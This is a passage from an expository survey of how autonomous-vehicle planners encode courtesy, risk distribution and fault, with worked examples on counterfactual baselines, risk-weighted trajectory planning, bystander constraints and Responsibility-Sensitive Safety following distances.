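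The formula has the same form as the penalty for counterfactual harm. Sun and colleagues considered using the human's whole cost instead, but that would penalize the car for delays it didn't cause, which might make it too cautious. The "max" means that the car gets no bonus for leaving her better off than in the alternative world. They justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people care more about losses than about gains. But people still give gains some weight in that account, so it doesn't fully match a formula that ignores them.

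### Three alternative worlds

Sun and colleagues define C_alt in three ways, supposing that the robot car is absent from the road, that it carries on as before (by holding its speed, for example), or that it drives solely to lower the human's cost.

Suppose a human driver is waiting to pull out of a side road. A robot car is about to pass with a queue of other cars close behind it, so she will wait 6 seconds whether or not the robot car is there. The robot car could instead stop across the side road to let its passenger out, which would make her wait 9 seconds, or slow down and hold back the queue so that she can leave after 2 seconds. The last three columns give the courtesy term under each alternative.

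| Robot car's choice | Human's wait | Absent | Carries on | Only helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop across the side road | 9 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Drive past | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hold back the queue | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the alternative is that the car is absent or carries on, the courtesy cost penalizes it only for the 3 seconds it adds to the human driver's time. It also adds a penalty of 4 for driving past if the alternative is that the car only helps her, because the car could have saved her 4 seconds.

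This can change what the car does. Suppose the car's own passenger loses no time if the car stops, 3 seconds if it drives past and 8 seconds if it holds back the queue. At λc = 2, the totals for stopping, driving past and holding back the queue are 6, 3 and 8 under the absent and carrying-on alternatives, so the car drives past. Under the helping alternative they are 14, 11 and 8, so it holds back the queue. Under the other two alternatives it would never hold back the queue, however high λc was, because driving past already has a courtesy cost of 0.

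The asymmetry weight w is infinite here under the absent and carrying-on alternatives, because the car's cost never includes delays from other sources. A designer could make w finite by adding μ times the human's whole cost to the car's cost, which would give w = (μ + λc)/μ.

Under the helping alternative, w is 1. No plan can give the human a lower cost than a car that does only what helps her most, so the "max" never takes effect and the courtesy term is her whole cost minus a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change which plan has the lowest cost, so the car behaves exactly as it would under the whole-cost version that Sun and colleagues rejected.

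The carrying-on alternative has a different weakness. It assumes that the car repeats its latest control, so the comparison changes as the car acts, much as the stepwise inaction baseline does. Once the car has begun to steer into the human's lane, carrying on means steering further in, and the braking this forces on the human no longer counts as extra.

Some designers measure discourtesy against a fixed reference instead of an alternative world. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the difference between the human's speed and the speed limit. A human slowed by a traffic jam therefore raises the car's cost as much as one slowed by the car.

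### Predicting the human's response

The planner needs a prediction of how the human driver will respond to each plan. Sun and colleagues assume that the planner is given her cost function, and that she chooses the response that minimises it without trying to influence the robot car. For any sequence of steering and acceleration by the robot car, the planner can then calculate her response and the cost to each driver. It searches for an approximately optimal plan by optimising one driver's controls while holding the other's fixed, and then swapping.

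The planner looks ahead one second, in 10 steps of 0.1 seconds, carries out the first step and plans again. A delay that would start after that second does not affect the current decision. The method also assumes that the human always finds her best response, although Sun and colleagues introduced courtesy partly because people are not perfectly rational. A driver who reacts late may have to brake harder than the planner predicts.

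### Simulated manoeuvres

Sun and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation at one-tenth scale, with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. In one test, both cars travel at 0.85 m/s in neighbouring lanes, and the robot car tries to merge in front of the human driver. The selfish car leaves a small gap, so the human has to brake. As λc rises, the gap grows and she brakes less, until she can hold her speed. When both cars start at 0.9 m/s, the selfish car accelerates and cuts in, while a courteous car slows down and merges behind her.

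When turning left across the human driver's path, the selfish car goes at once and makes her brake, while the courteous car waits in the middle of the intersection until she has passed. The choice among the three alternative worlds makes no difference in these tests, because she would have kept her speed in all of them.

The choice of baseline does matter when the human wants to turn right and the robot car is approaching from her left. If the baseline is that the robot car is absent or only helping, she could turn immediately, so the courteous car brakes and lets her go first. If the baseline is that the robot car carries on, she would have to slow down anyway. The robot car then adds nothing to the courtesy term by going first and would earn no credit for braking, so the "courteous" car goes first.

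Sun and colleagues describe no term for right of way in either driver's cost, so the choice of alternative determines who goes first. The lane-changing reward in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) includes such a term, which penalises the car for intruding on an area where another vehicle has priority.

In one scenario, an obstacle blocks the robot car's lane on a two-way road. To get past, the car has to use the human's lane while she is coming the other way. The selfish car goes first, while the courteous one waits for her to pass. Sun and colleagues then added a third car behind the robot car and used the helping alternative, which produced the oddest manoeuvre. At a high enough λc, the robot car backs up to stop the third car from overtaking until the human has passed.

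The robot car delays the third car to spare the human driver because its cost function gives the third car's costs no weight. If courtesy were measured against what would happen without the robot car, it would have no reason to block a car that would have got in the human's way anyway. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the manoeuvre may be impractical on real roads, but suggest that it could suit cases where people have priority over other autonomous vehicles.

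### Fitting the term to recorded lane changes

To find out whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues used the NGSIM dataset, which contains vehicle paths recorded by cameras on buildings beside a highway. They selected 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and used 100 to fit the model and 53 to test it.

They fitted the cost function by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that would explain observed behaviour. The method assumes that the probability of a driver taking a path rises exponentially as its cost falls, and finds the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. They fitted the function once with only selfish features (speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars) and once with the courtesy term added.

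The courtesy term improved the fit to the 100 training examples, but adding a feature usually improves the training fit. The 53 test examples are better evidence. On these, the paths planned with the courtesy term were closer on average to the real ones and left more space for the driver behind.

The fitted courtesy weight, λc, was 98,900, relative to a weight of 1 for reaching the target lane. The features have different units, so λc does not measure how much drivers care about one another. Adding courtesy also changed the other weights considerably. The weight on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 580 to 67,000, so the smoother merges may not be due to the courtesy term alone.

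The team compared a model with the courtesy cost to one without it, but did not test a model that used the other driver's whole cost. The courtesy model and the whole-cost model would often make the same predictions in an ordinary lane change, so the result does not show that drivers treat imposed inconvenience differently from help withheld. The data also include only completed lane changes, so they show how people merge but not when they decide against merging.

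### Learned weights and local manners

Sun and colleagues suggest learning λc from recorded driving if the car should be as courteous as a human driver. They say designers might want it to be more courteous than that, particularly when it is empty. They also warn that a model of how people drive may not be the right objective for a machine.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) gives an idea of how much a learned weight could depend on the source of its data. Wang, Sun and colleagues define courtesy as keeping the other driver's likely behaviour close to what it would be if the car were absent. They also model egoism and "confidence", a preference for making the other driver predictable, and estimate which of the three dominates at each moment. They applied this to 219 encounters between a car entering a roundabout and a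 car already inside, recorded at three roundabouts.

| Roundabout | Encounters | Share of time courtesy dominated among entering drivers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, stop signs | 168 | 49% |
| United States, yield signs | 25 | 31% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 14.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two yield-sign roundabouts to culture. But the data cover one roundabout and about 25 encounters in each country, so road layout could explain the difference just as well. The 49% probably reflects some obedience to the stop sign, since drivers have to stop there.

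In a related 2018 paper, *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, three of the *Courteous Autonomous Cars* team expected drivers with right of way to care less about courtesy. But Wang and colleagues found that courtesy dominated 43% of the time among drivers inside the stop-sign roundabout, who had right of way. Their method counts a quick exit as courteous because it clears the way for the other driver, but an impatient driver would leave quickly too.

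Estimating each driver's weights, rather than assuming that everyone is selfish, reduced the prediction error one second ahead by about 19% for entering drivers and 3% for those inside. In simulation, encounters ended after 4.38 seconds with a purely courteous car and 4.63 seconds with a selfish one. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to cooperation.

A single average also hides variation between drivers. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) learns a probability distribution over who will give way in a given situation. In another approach, *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) sets a budget for the robot's inconvenience, measured as the percentage by which its plan costs more than its ideal plan with nobody else around.

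These weights come from drivers who were trading lost seconds and hard braking against their own progress, so they don't establish how to weigh injuries. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), by contrast, weighs the risk that a plan imposes on each road user.

### More than one driver

Sun and colleagues' car is courteous to one human at a time. They expect that being courteous to everyone on a busy road would be hard, but easier than maximising everyone's welfare, because a courteous car only has to avoid making people worse off.

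*Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) handles several neighbouring vehicles by dropping the comparison with an alternative world. Its objective penalizes the car for the highest collision risk it perceives with any nearby vehicle, whatever caused that risk. In simulation, a higher weight on this risk produced wider gaps without slowing the car down. In a test on recorded highway traffic, the car at one point drove along the line between two lanes because the vehicles on both sides were close to it.

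*FORESEE* (2026), a lane-changing model for connected vehicles, is designed to keep the vehicles involved from braking harshly. It uses information from every connected vehicle in range, while an older model, MOBIL, accounts for only the adjacent ones.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, October 2026) applies the absent-car alternative to whole cities. Its cars choose routes rather than merging manoeuvres. Each car's cost is its own travel time plus a weight times the delay it causes all other vehicles. To measure that delay, the team reruns the day's traffic without the car, keeping every other vehicle's route and departure time the same.

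In a simulation of Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them autonomous, selfish routing made human drivers' trips 1.66% longer than before the autonomous cars arrived. With a weight of 0.1 on delays to others, the increase was 1.06%. With that weight, the autonomous cars' trips became 3.79% shorter, compared with 3.74% under selfish routing. This difference is far smaller than the variation between runs.

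Psarou and colleagues allow the delay to be negative, so a car also earns credit for speeding others up, which removes the asymmetry. If everyone else's choices are held fixed, travel times in the simulation without the car are the same whichever route it takes. The car therefore ranks its routes as if everyone else's full travel time counted against it, and w is 1. Subtracting the travel times from the simulation without the car still helps it learn, because this removes differences between days that the car did not cause.

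By the same reasoning, a weight of 1 should make each car choose the route that minimises total travel time. In practice, a weight of 0.2 already gave worse results than 0.1 for traffic as a whole, possibly because each car has to learn from a noisy sum of small delays to about a thousand other vehicles.

The courtesy cost takes a lot of computation, since 414 cars and 10,000 training days require about 4.1 million extra simulations. Applying it to only the 40% of autonomous cars with the most influence on traffic cut this to about 2.5 million and kept roughly two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers. But when only a few cars are courteous, they can be worse off. When the team applied the cost to only the most influential 10%, those cars' trips were 0.18% longer than before the switch to autonomous cars, while the selfish cars' trips were 4.21% shorter.

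## Swerving into a bystander: risk-minimising planners and constraints

A courtesy cost covers lost seconds and hard braking. When a crash is close, the harms are injuries, and the choice of default action matters far more. Suppose a car is about to hit five people in its lane and could swerve into one person beside the road instead. If keeping to the lane counts as doing nothing, the car drives into the five whenever the asymmetry weight w is above 5, but if keeping to the lane counts as driving into five people, the car swerves at every w.

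### Whether a car that stays on course omits anything

Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that a driver can do harm without moving. In her example, a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver, distracted or too scared, does not swerve. She thinks we would still treat him as doing harm, because we treat a car as an extension of its driver's body. By contrast, a man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy and chooses not to block it with a stone only allows the harm, even though he wants it to happen.

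Quinn explains such cases by the agent's control and intention. In one of his examples, a rescuer is travelling by train to five people in danger when he sees someone on the track ahead. If the rescuer could stop the train but lets it run on for the sake of the five, Quinn counts him as doing harm. Woollard replies that the man with the log also has control and a bad intention but does not do the harm. She adds that the skidding driver does harm without intending to.

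On her own account, an agent does harm if an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the injury. "The boulder rolled down the hill" is a substantial fact. "My car was not in the boulder's path" is not, because it is only the absence of something of mine, so it breaks the chain. When a car runs someone over, the chain includes the car's motion.

An autonomous car has no driver, so it can't be an extension of a driver's body. Woollard thinks there may be no single correct answer to whose action a crash is, and that society may have to settle by convention whether to attribute the car's actions to its owner, its manufacturer or the car itself. But she rejects the idea that nobody does harm when such a car hits someone. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in its path. If the car stops,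 the delay will kill the passenger. Woollard holds that it must still stop, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm.

A lane-following default gives the opposite result. The pedestrian's death then counts as unprevented harm and the passenger's as caused harm, so the car runs over the pedestrian at any w above 1.

The car's earlier choices are a further reason to doubt that staying on course is an omission. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 4 metres from 30 km/h. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops in time from 30 km/h but hits her at about 21 km/h from 50 km/h. That collision counts as unavoidable if the comparison starts when the child appears, but as harm the car caused if the comparison starts a few seconds earlier, with slowing down beside parked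 cars as the default. The same issue arises with the choice of route if the car could have avoided a school at closing time.

Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* gives conditions that help decide how far back to look for responsibility. A person is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if she could have known that her action might create it, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily. Kauppinen applies these conditions to the decision to drive, but they fit the choice of speed and route equally well.

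### A parked car, failed brakes and an occupied lane

When a runaway trailer rolls past a parked car towards two pedestrians, the car contributes only by not being in the way. Staying put is therefore a clear case of allowing harm, but that alone does not make it permissible. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An autonomous car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, which will kill him but save them. Keeling says that requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding.

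Woollard asks who would face this demand if the car were empty. People are permitted to refuse to help partly because their bodies are their own, but a car has no comparable claim to its bodywork. Its programmers already have to specify some response, so requiring them to choose a rescue need not burden them further. She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. If the car has passengers, using it as a barrier puts their bodies at risk, and the objection is then about harming them. So for an empty car, a designer can justify a high w by the harm the car would do to the motorcyclist, but not by the burden on the car.

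A car whose brakes have failed is closer to Foot's runaway tram, whose driver should do the least injury he can. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, suggest that the person who writes the car's software is less like this driver than like a bystander at a switch, who merely allows harm by leaving the switch alone. The comparison seems to fit a stranger with a remote control better than it fits a manufacturer, which built the brakes and put the car on the road.

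In a third kind of case, someone enters the vehicle's lane. Kauppinen imagines three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, is too late to brake and can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man called Sven is walking. Kauppinen thinks Ricky must not steer towards Sven. On Woollard's account, Ricky would be doing harm whichever way she went, so the distinction between doing and allowing does not explain why Sven has more protection. Kauppinen's explanation is that the students, unlike Sven, created the danger.

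He pairs this with a case in which three marathon runners follow a misleading sign, jump over a barrier and land in front of a car. They had good reason to think the road was closed, so they are not responsible for the danger, and the driver should steer towards the one person on the other side. A planner that receives only positions and speeds would get almost the same input in both cases. If staying in the lane is the default, a single asymmetry weight cannot give both answers either, because the numbers of people are the same.

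### Adding up everyone's risk

Many engineers avoid these questions by treating every possible path alike. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner of this kind, which appeared in a journal in 2023. At each time step it generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user:

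risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

A neural network predicts where the other road users will be, along with the uncertainty in each prediction, and the planner derives the collision probability from this. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, which stands for the probability of a serious injury. The team fitted it to American crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It rises with the sudden change of velocity, Δv, that the crash would cause:

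Δv = closing speed × (other party's mass / combined mass)
harm = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀, c₁ and c_area come from the crash data, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The model leaves out age and sex and gives no value to property.

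Collision probabilities at successive moments are not independent, so the planner takes the highest risk along a path as that road user's risk for the whole path. It then combines the risks:

risk cost = B × average risk + E × average difference in risk between pairs of road users + M × (greatest possible harm)^γ − B × responsibility discount

The first term favours the lowest total risk. The second penalises a path that puts nearly all the risk on one person. The third depends only on how bad the worst possible collision would be, regardless of its probability, and the constant γ, which is at least 1, reduces this term's influence. The designer chooses the weights B, E and M.

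The responsibility discount multiplies each road user's risk by a number r, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A cyclist whose r is 0.5 has half the usual influence on the total-risk part of the cost. Breaking a traffic rule raises r. To detect this, the planner calculates everywhere a road user could legally reach and assigns that road user responsibility for any collision outside that area. Drivers of heavy vehicles also get a small r because of the danger they bring to the road, and a driver who could have avoided a rear-end crash gets a larger one.

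Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner will never try to increase a responsible person's risk as an end in itself. This holds only if the discount is an average, like the first term, but the printed formula appears to use a sum. With four road users and an r of 0.5 for a cyclist, the first term would add a quarter of the cyclist's risk and the discount would subtract half of it, so endangering the cyclist would improve the planner's score. Dividing the discount by the number of road users removes the problem.

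None of these terms depends on whether the car stays in its lane or swerves, so w is 1. The responsibility discount treats people differently according to who produced the danger, and that person could be in the lane or beside it.

The team tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous, and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to all other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of crashes.

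The test left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. It also weighted the principles equally, which the team offers only as an example. According to the team's university in Munich (TUM, 2023), the software had been tested only in simulation up to then, and the next step was to try it on a research vehicle.

### Risk from each road user's side

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, published in February 2026, objects that planners such as this one estimate risk only from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may predict both vehicles' paths exactly and so calculate a low risk. The other driver, who does not know what the car will do, faces a higher risk. This objection holds, but the paper also claims that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each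 party. That seems too strong, since the planner's harm formula uses both parties' masses and treats pedestrians separately.

The new planner calculates two risks for each encounter, one using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and one using that road user's estimated uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" setting minimises the first, an "altruistic" setting minimises the second, and a "collective" setting minimises their average. All three also reward progress along the route.

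The team ran 683 scenarios involving junctions, merges and a highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer. In one left-turn scenario, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle while the collective car waited.

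There is no working model of what other drivers expect from an autonomous car, so the researchers set the uncertainty about those expectations by hand to low, moderate or high. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths whatever the car did. The percentages therefore show how the planner trades one estimated risk against another, but not how many injuries it would prevent. Here too, w is 1, because the planner does not distinguish risks created by the car's swerve from those already present.

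### Protecting people who are not involved

Hübner and White think that a car should minimise harm among the people involved in an impending crash, subject to a constraint that protects everyone else. They compare unconstrained harm minimisation with John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save two or more patients. The lottery would raise everyone's chance of survival, but most people find it unacceptable. To Hübner and White, it seems similarly wrong for a car to drive into a café to avoid a worse crash on the road.

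They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" and do not choose between them. Under the first, people are uninvolved if they would be unaffected by the car taking no action. Under the second, they are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the risks of traffic. A driver in the next lane is uninvolved under the first definition but involved under the second. Customers in the café are involved under the first but not the second if a car with failed brakes is already heading for them.

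The first definition depends on a default action, so it raises the moving-car question again. The second needs no default action, but it gives a motorist in the next lane no special protection from a swerve. It also requires someone to decide what a cyclist or a pedestrian at a crossing has accepted.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government adopted a rule that those involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This rule is closer to the second definition. However, it is unclear whether "sacrifice" includes slightly raising a bystander's risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite the commission's code in support of balancing risks.

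The engineer Chris Gerdes and his colleagues start instead from the duty of care that road users already owe one another in law. If someone breaches that duty and puts an autonomous car on a collision course, the car should try to avoid the crash, but not by breaching its own duty to a third person. This rule would protect Sven on his footpath and a careful driver in the next lane. It gives less guidance when the brakes fail, because there may be no other road user at fault. The proposal resembles rules that assign fault for a crash, except that the car applies it while choosing a path.

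### One swerve, three ways to write the rule

A designer can write such protection into an optimiser as a large weight on a bystander's risk, as a hard constraint or as a strict priority order. Suppose two cyclists fall in front of a car while a pedestrian is standing on the pavement. Each person the car hits suffers 0.5 units of harm, and its passengers are safe. The car has three possible paths:

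| Path | Chance of hitting both cyclists | Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Total risk to cyclists | Risk to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 80% | 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Brake and move partly aside | 40% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 2% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.3 |

A planner that minimises total risk swerves, because 0.32 is less than 0.42 or 0.801. If it multiplies the pedestrian's risk by w, it swerves when w is below about 1.4, moves partly aside when w is between 1.4 and 21, and brakes in its lane when w is above 21. Weighting is the simplest method to add to an existing planner, and Keeling points out that a utility function can give a death different values depending on whether the car killed the person or let them die. But any finite weight permits a swerve onto the pavement if enough people are in the road.

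A hard constraint is meant to rule that out. But if it requires the pedestrian's risk to be 0, none of the three paths meets it, because even braking carries a small risk that the car will skid onto the pavement. The optimiser then returns no path, and the car's behaviour depends on the designer's fallback. Hübner and White expect constraints to handle uncertainty better than calculations of harm do, but a constraint on outcomes still needs a probability above which it applies.

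If the risk limit is 0.01, the planner can only brake in the lane. If the limit is 0.05, it can also move partly aside, and it does so because that is better for the cyclists. The designer must now choose a limit instead of w. With a limit of 0.01, the planner again has no permitted path if the pedestrian steps closer to the kerb and the risk from braking rises to 0.011.

The constraint could instead forbid the car from raising the pedestrian's risk above what it would be under a default action. If the default is braking in the lane, the car can always meet the constraint by braking. But it then cannot steer around anything if doing so adds any risk to someone nearby. Allowing a small increase in risk would fix this, though the designer would have to choose the limit.

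Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts paths into four levels: valid, above the maximum acceptable risk, leading to a collision, and physically impossible. It chooses from the best level that contains a path. If no path is valid, it ignores comfort and speed and minimises only the risk cost. The risk limit applies to everyone, whether involved or not. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* tested such limits in 2,000 simulated scenarios and found that lower limits can reduce risk.

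In the example, the risk cost with equal weights favours the middle path. If we leave out the passengers and the third term, which is the same for every path, the costs are about 0.53 for braking in the lane, 0.26 for moving partly aside and 0.30 for swerving. The car stays off the pavement because swerving would concentrate the risk on one person. That reason does not depend on the pedestrian being a bystander. If there were one cyclist and two pedestrians with the same individual risks, the term for differences in risk would not change for any path.

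de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, also combine a constraint with a fallback. Their planner discards every action that leads to a collision. If no action remains, it estimates the harm to each road user from the change of velocity and the person's physical vulnerability, then applies one of three ethical policies. The utilitarian policy minimises total harm and would swerve in the example. The contractarian policy starts from the path with the most equal harms and reduces the largest harm only if this makes nobody else worse off, so it would move partly aside. The egalitarian policy minimises total harm with an extra penalty for unequal harms. None of the three gives more protection to people who are uninvolved.

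A planner with a strict priority order always returns a path. It first minimises the pedestrian's risk and uses the cyclists' risk only to break ties, so here it brakes in its lane. But exact ties are rare when risks are continuous. Suppose a slight turn of the wheel would cut the cyclists' risk from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise the pedestrian's from 0.001 to 0.0011. The planner would keep the wheel straight, which a weighted planner would do only if w were above 3,000.

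Designers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties. With a tolerance of 0.01, the car turns the wheel slightly. Kauppinen describes a similar order for types of injury, in which the car first avoids deaths and tries to avoid permanent disabilities only when the chance of causing a death is negligible. A designer has to give "negligible" a value, which works the same way as the tolerance.

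| Method | Setting | Choice among the three original paths |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the pedestrian's risk | Below 1.4 | Swerve |
| | 1.4 to 21 | Move partly aside |
| | Above 21 | Brake in lane |
| Limit on the pedestrian's risk | 0 | None permitted |
| | 0.01 | Brake in lane |
| | 0.05 | Move partly aside |
| Priority order | Pedestrian first | Brake in lane |

Hübner and White also argue that fixed constraints make a car's behaviour easier for other road users to predict. This is plausible for a rule such as "never drive onto the pavement", but less so for a limit on estimated risk, because nobody outside the car can see when the estimate crosses the limit. However, the pavement rule would keep the car off an empty pavement even when driving onto it would save both cyclists.

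### The person who chose to drive

Kauppinen argues that passengers should by default bear more of the risk than bystanders. In his main example, Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained, but a freak fault sends it towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or steer into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen concludes that it should steer into the ravine because Jerry, though not to blame, chose an activity that he knew could endanger others, and Janey did not.

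He grants that a human driver in Jerry's position might be permitted to save herself, because morality may not require people to give up their own lives. But the car's programmer is a third party and does not have that excuse. The argument also has exceptions. Someone driving a heart attack patient to hospital, for example, had no reasonable alternative and is not liable.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that an owner whose car crashes has done nothing different from other owners and is merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not the unfairness of making someone else bear the consequences of one's choice. Because Jerry's share of responsibility is small, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose between the two paths at random, with probabilities that reflect the difference between him and Janey. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters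 but thinks other distinctions may matter too, including whether the user would count as killing the bystander.

In the example with the cyclists, suppose the car could also hit a wall, at a risk of 0.35 to its passenger and 0.02 to the cyclists. A planner that minimises total risk would still choose the pavement, where the total is 0.32 rather than 0.37. Under Kauppinen's default, the car would hit the wall if the cyclists had fallen through no fault of their own. If they had been riding recklessly, they would be more liable than the passenger, and the car should leave more of the risk with them. He doubts that present or near-future cars could recognise recklessness in time, since that requires judging what people knew and intended. He sees this as a reason to limit automated driving where cars often meet human drivers and pedestrians.

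The ethical valence approach, developed by Katherine Evans, de Moura and others, gives each road user a stronger or weaker claim to the car's protection. A separate moral profile determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against those of people outside. A designer could give a bystander a stronger claim than a passenger, or a passenger a stronger claim than a reckless cyclist. The planner would still need a way to combine those claims with the probability and severity of each injury.

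## Fault rules in driving: crashes a car causes and crashes it could have avoided

Most of the planners described so far compare risks without considering who created them. A fault rule sets out how road users must behave toward each other. A collision is at-fault if, under the rule, the car's own driving is to blame, usually because the car did something the rule forbids. Engineers use these rules to restrict what a car may do and to score it after a crash. Either way, they must decide whether the car is also at fault when someone else creates the danger and the car could have avoided the crash but did not.

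### Five rules from the duty of care

The best-known fault rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a safety guarantee that did not depend on test mileage. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the team thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

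No planner can guarantee that a car will never crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot escape if its neighbours steer into it. The team therefore tried to guarantee that the car would never cause a crash. They started from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others, and turned it into five rules:

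1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way, and do not insist on taking it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

They considered and rejected a stricter reading, under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. A car that drove this way would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the model into a logic of duties, describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. RSS therefore does not penalize a merge that makes another driver brake gently, whereas the cost function of Sun and colleagues' courteous car would.

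### The safe following distance

The first rule requires the rear car to keep a gap that is safe even if the car in front brakes suddenly. The model assumes that the rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or more, while the front car brakes at b_max or less. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe gap is

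d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or 0 if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car may travel before it stops, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at the hardest rate, 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at the gentlest rate, 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 441/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

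When the gap falls below this distance, each car has a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during its response time, and must then brake at no less than 4 m/s² until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that these responses prevent a collision. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the proper responses end it without a crash, so the next one starts from a safe gap too.

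The model also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if both distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was following the other, the rear car must brake. If they were side by side and one drifted across, the drifting car must stop drifting, and the other must avoid moving towards it but does not have to brake.

### When someone else creates the danger

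Without the fifth rule, a car could hold its speed while a careless driver drifted into it and not be responsible for the crash. The rule applies once the other driver has failed to respond properly. The planner predicts what will happen if that driver carries on the same way, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the crash and ends the danger. If any such manoeuvre respects the car's proper response to everyone else and stays within the limits on acceleration and braking, the car must perform one. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page adds that the car may break rules about lane lines or shoulders to do so.

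In the earlier example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the gap is 40.4 metres. It stops in 20 metres rather than 25. If the rear car brakes at only the minimum of 4 m/s², it will hit the front car at about 6 m/s. The front car is responsible because it braked harder than 8 m/s². But the rear car could stop just in time by braking at 4.5 m/s², so the fifth rule requires it to brake that hard. If it does not, it is also responsible.

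The rule matters more when the other party is a pedestrian. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) on a green light when a pedestrian steps out. With the same settings, the car needs 35 metres to stop at the gentlest permitted braking and 21 metres at the hardest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against the light inside the safe distance. That statement alone would excuse the car at any distance below 35 metres. The fifth rule still requires the car to brake hard if the pedestrian is between 21 and 35 metres away, because it can then stop in time.

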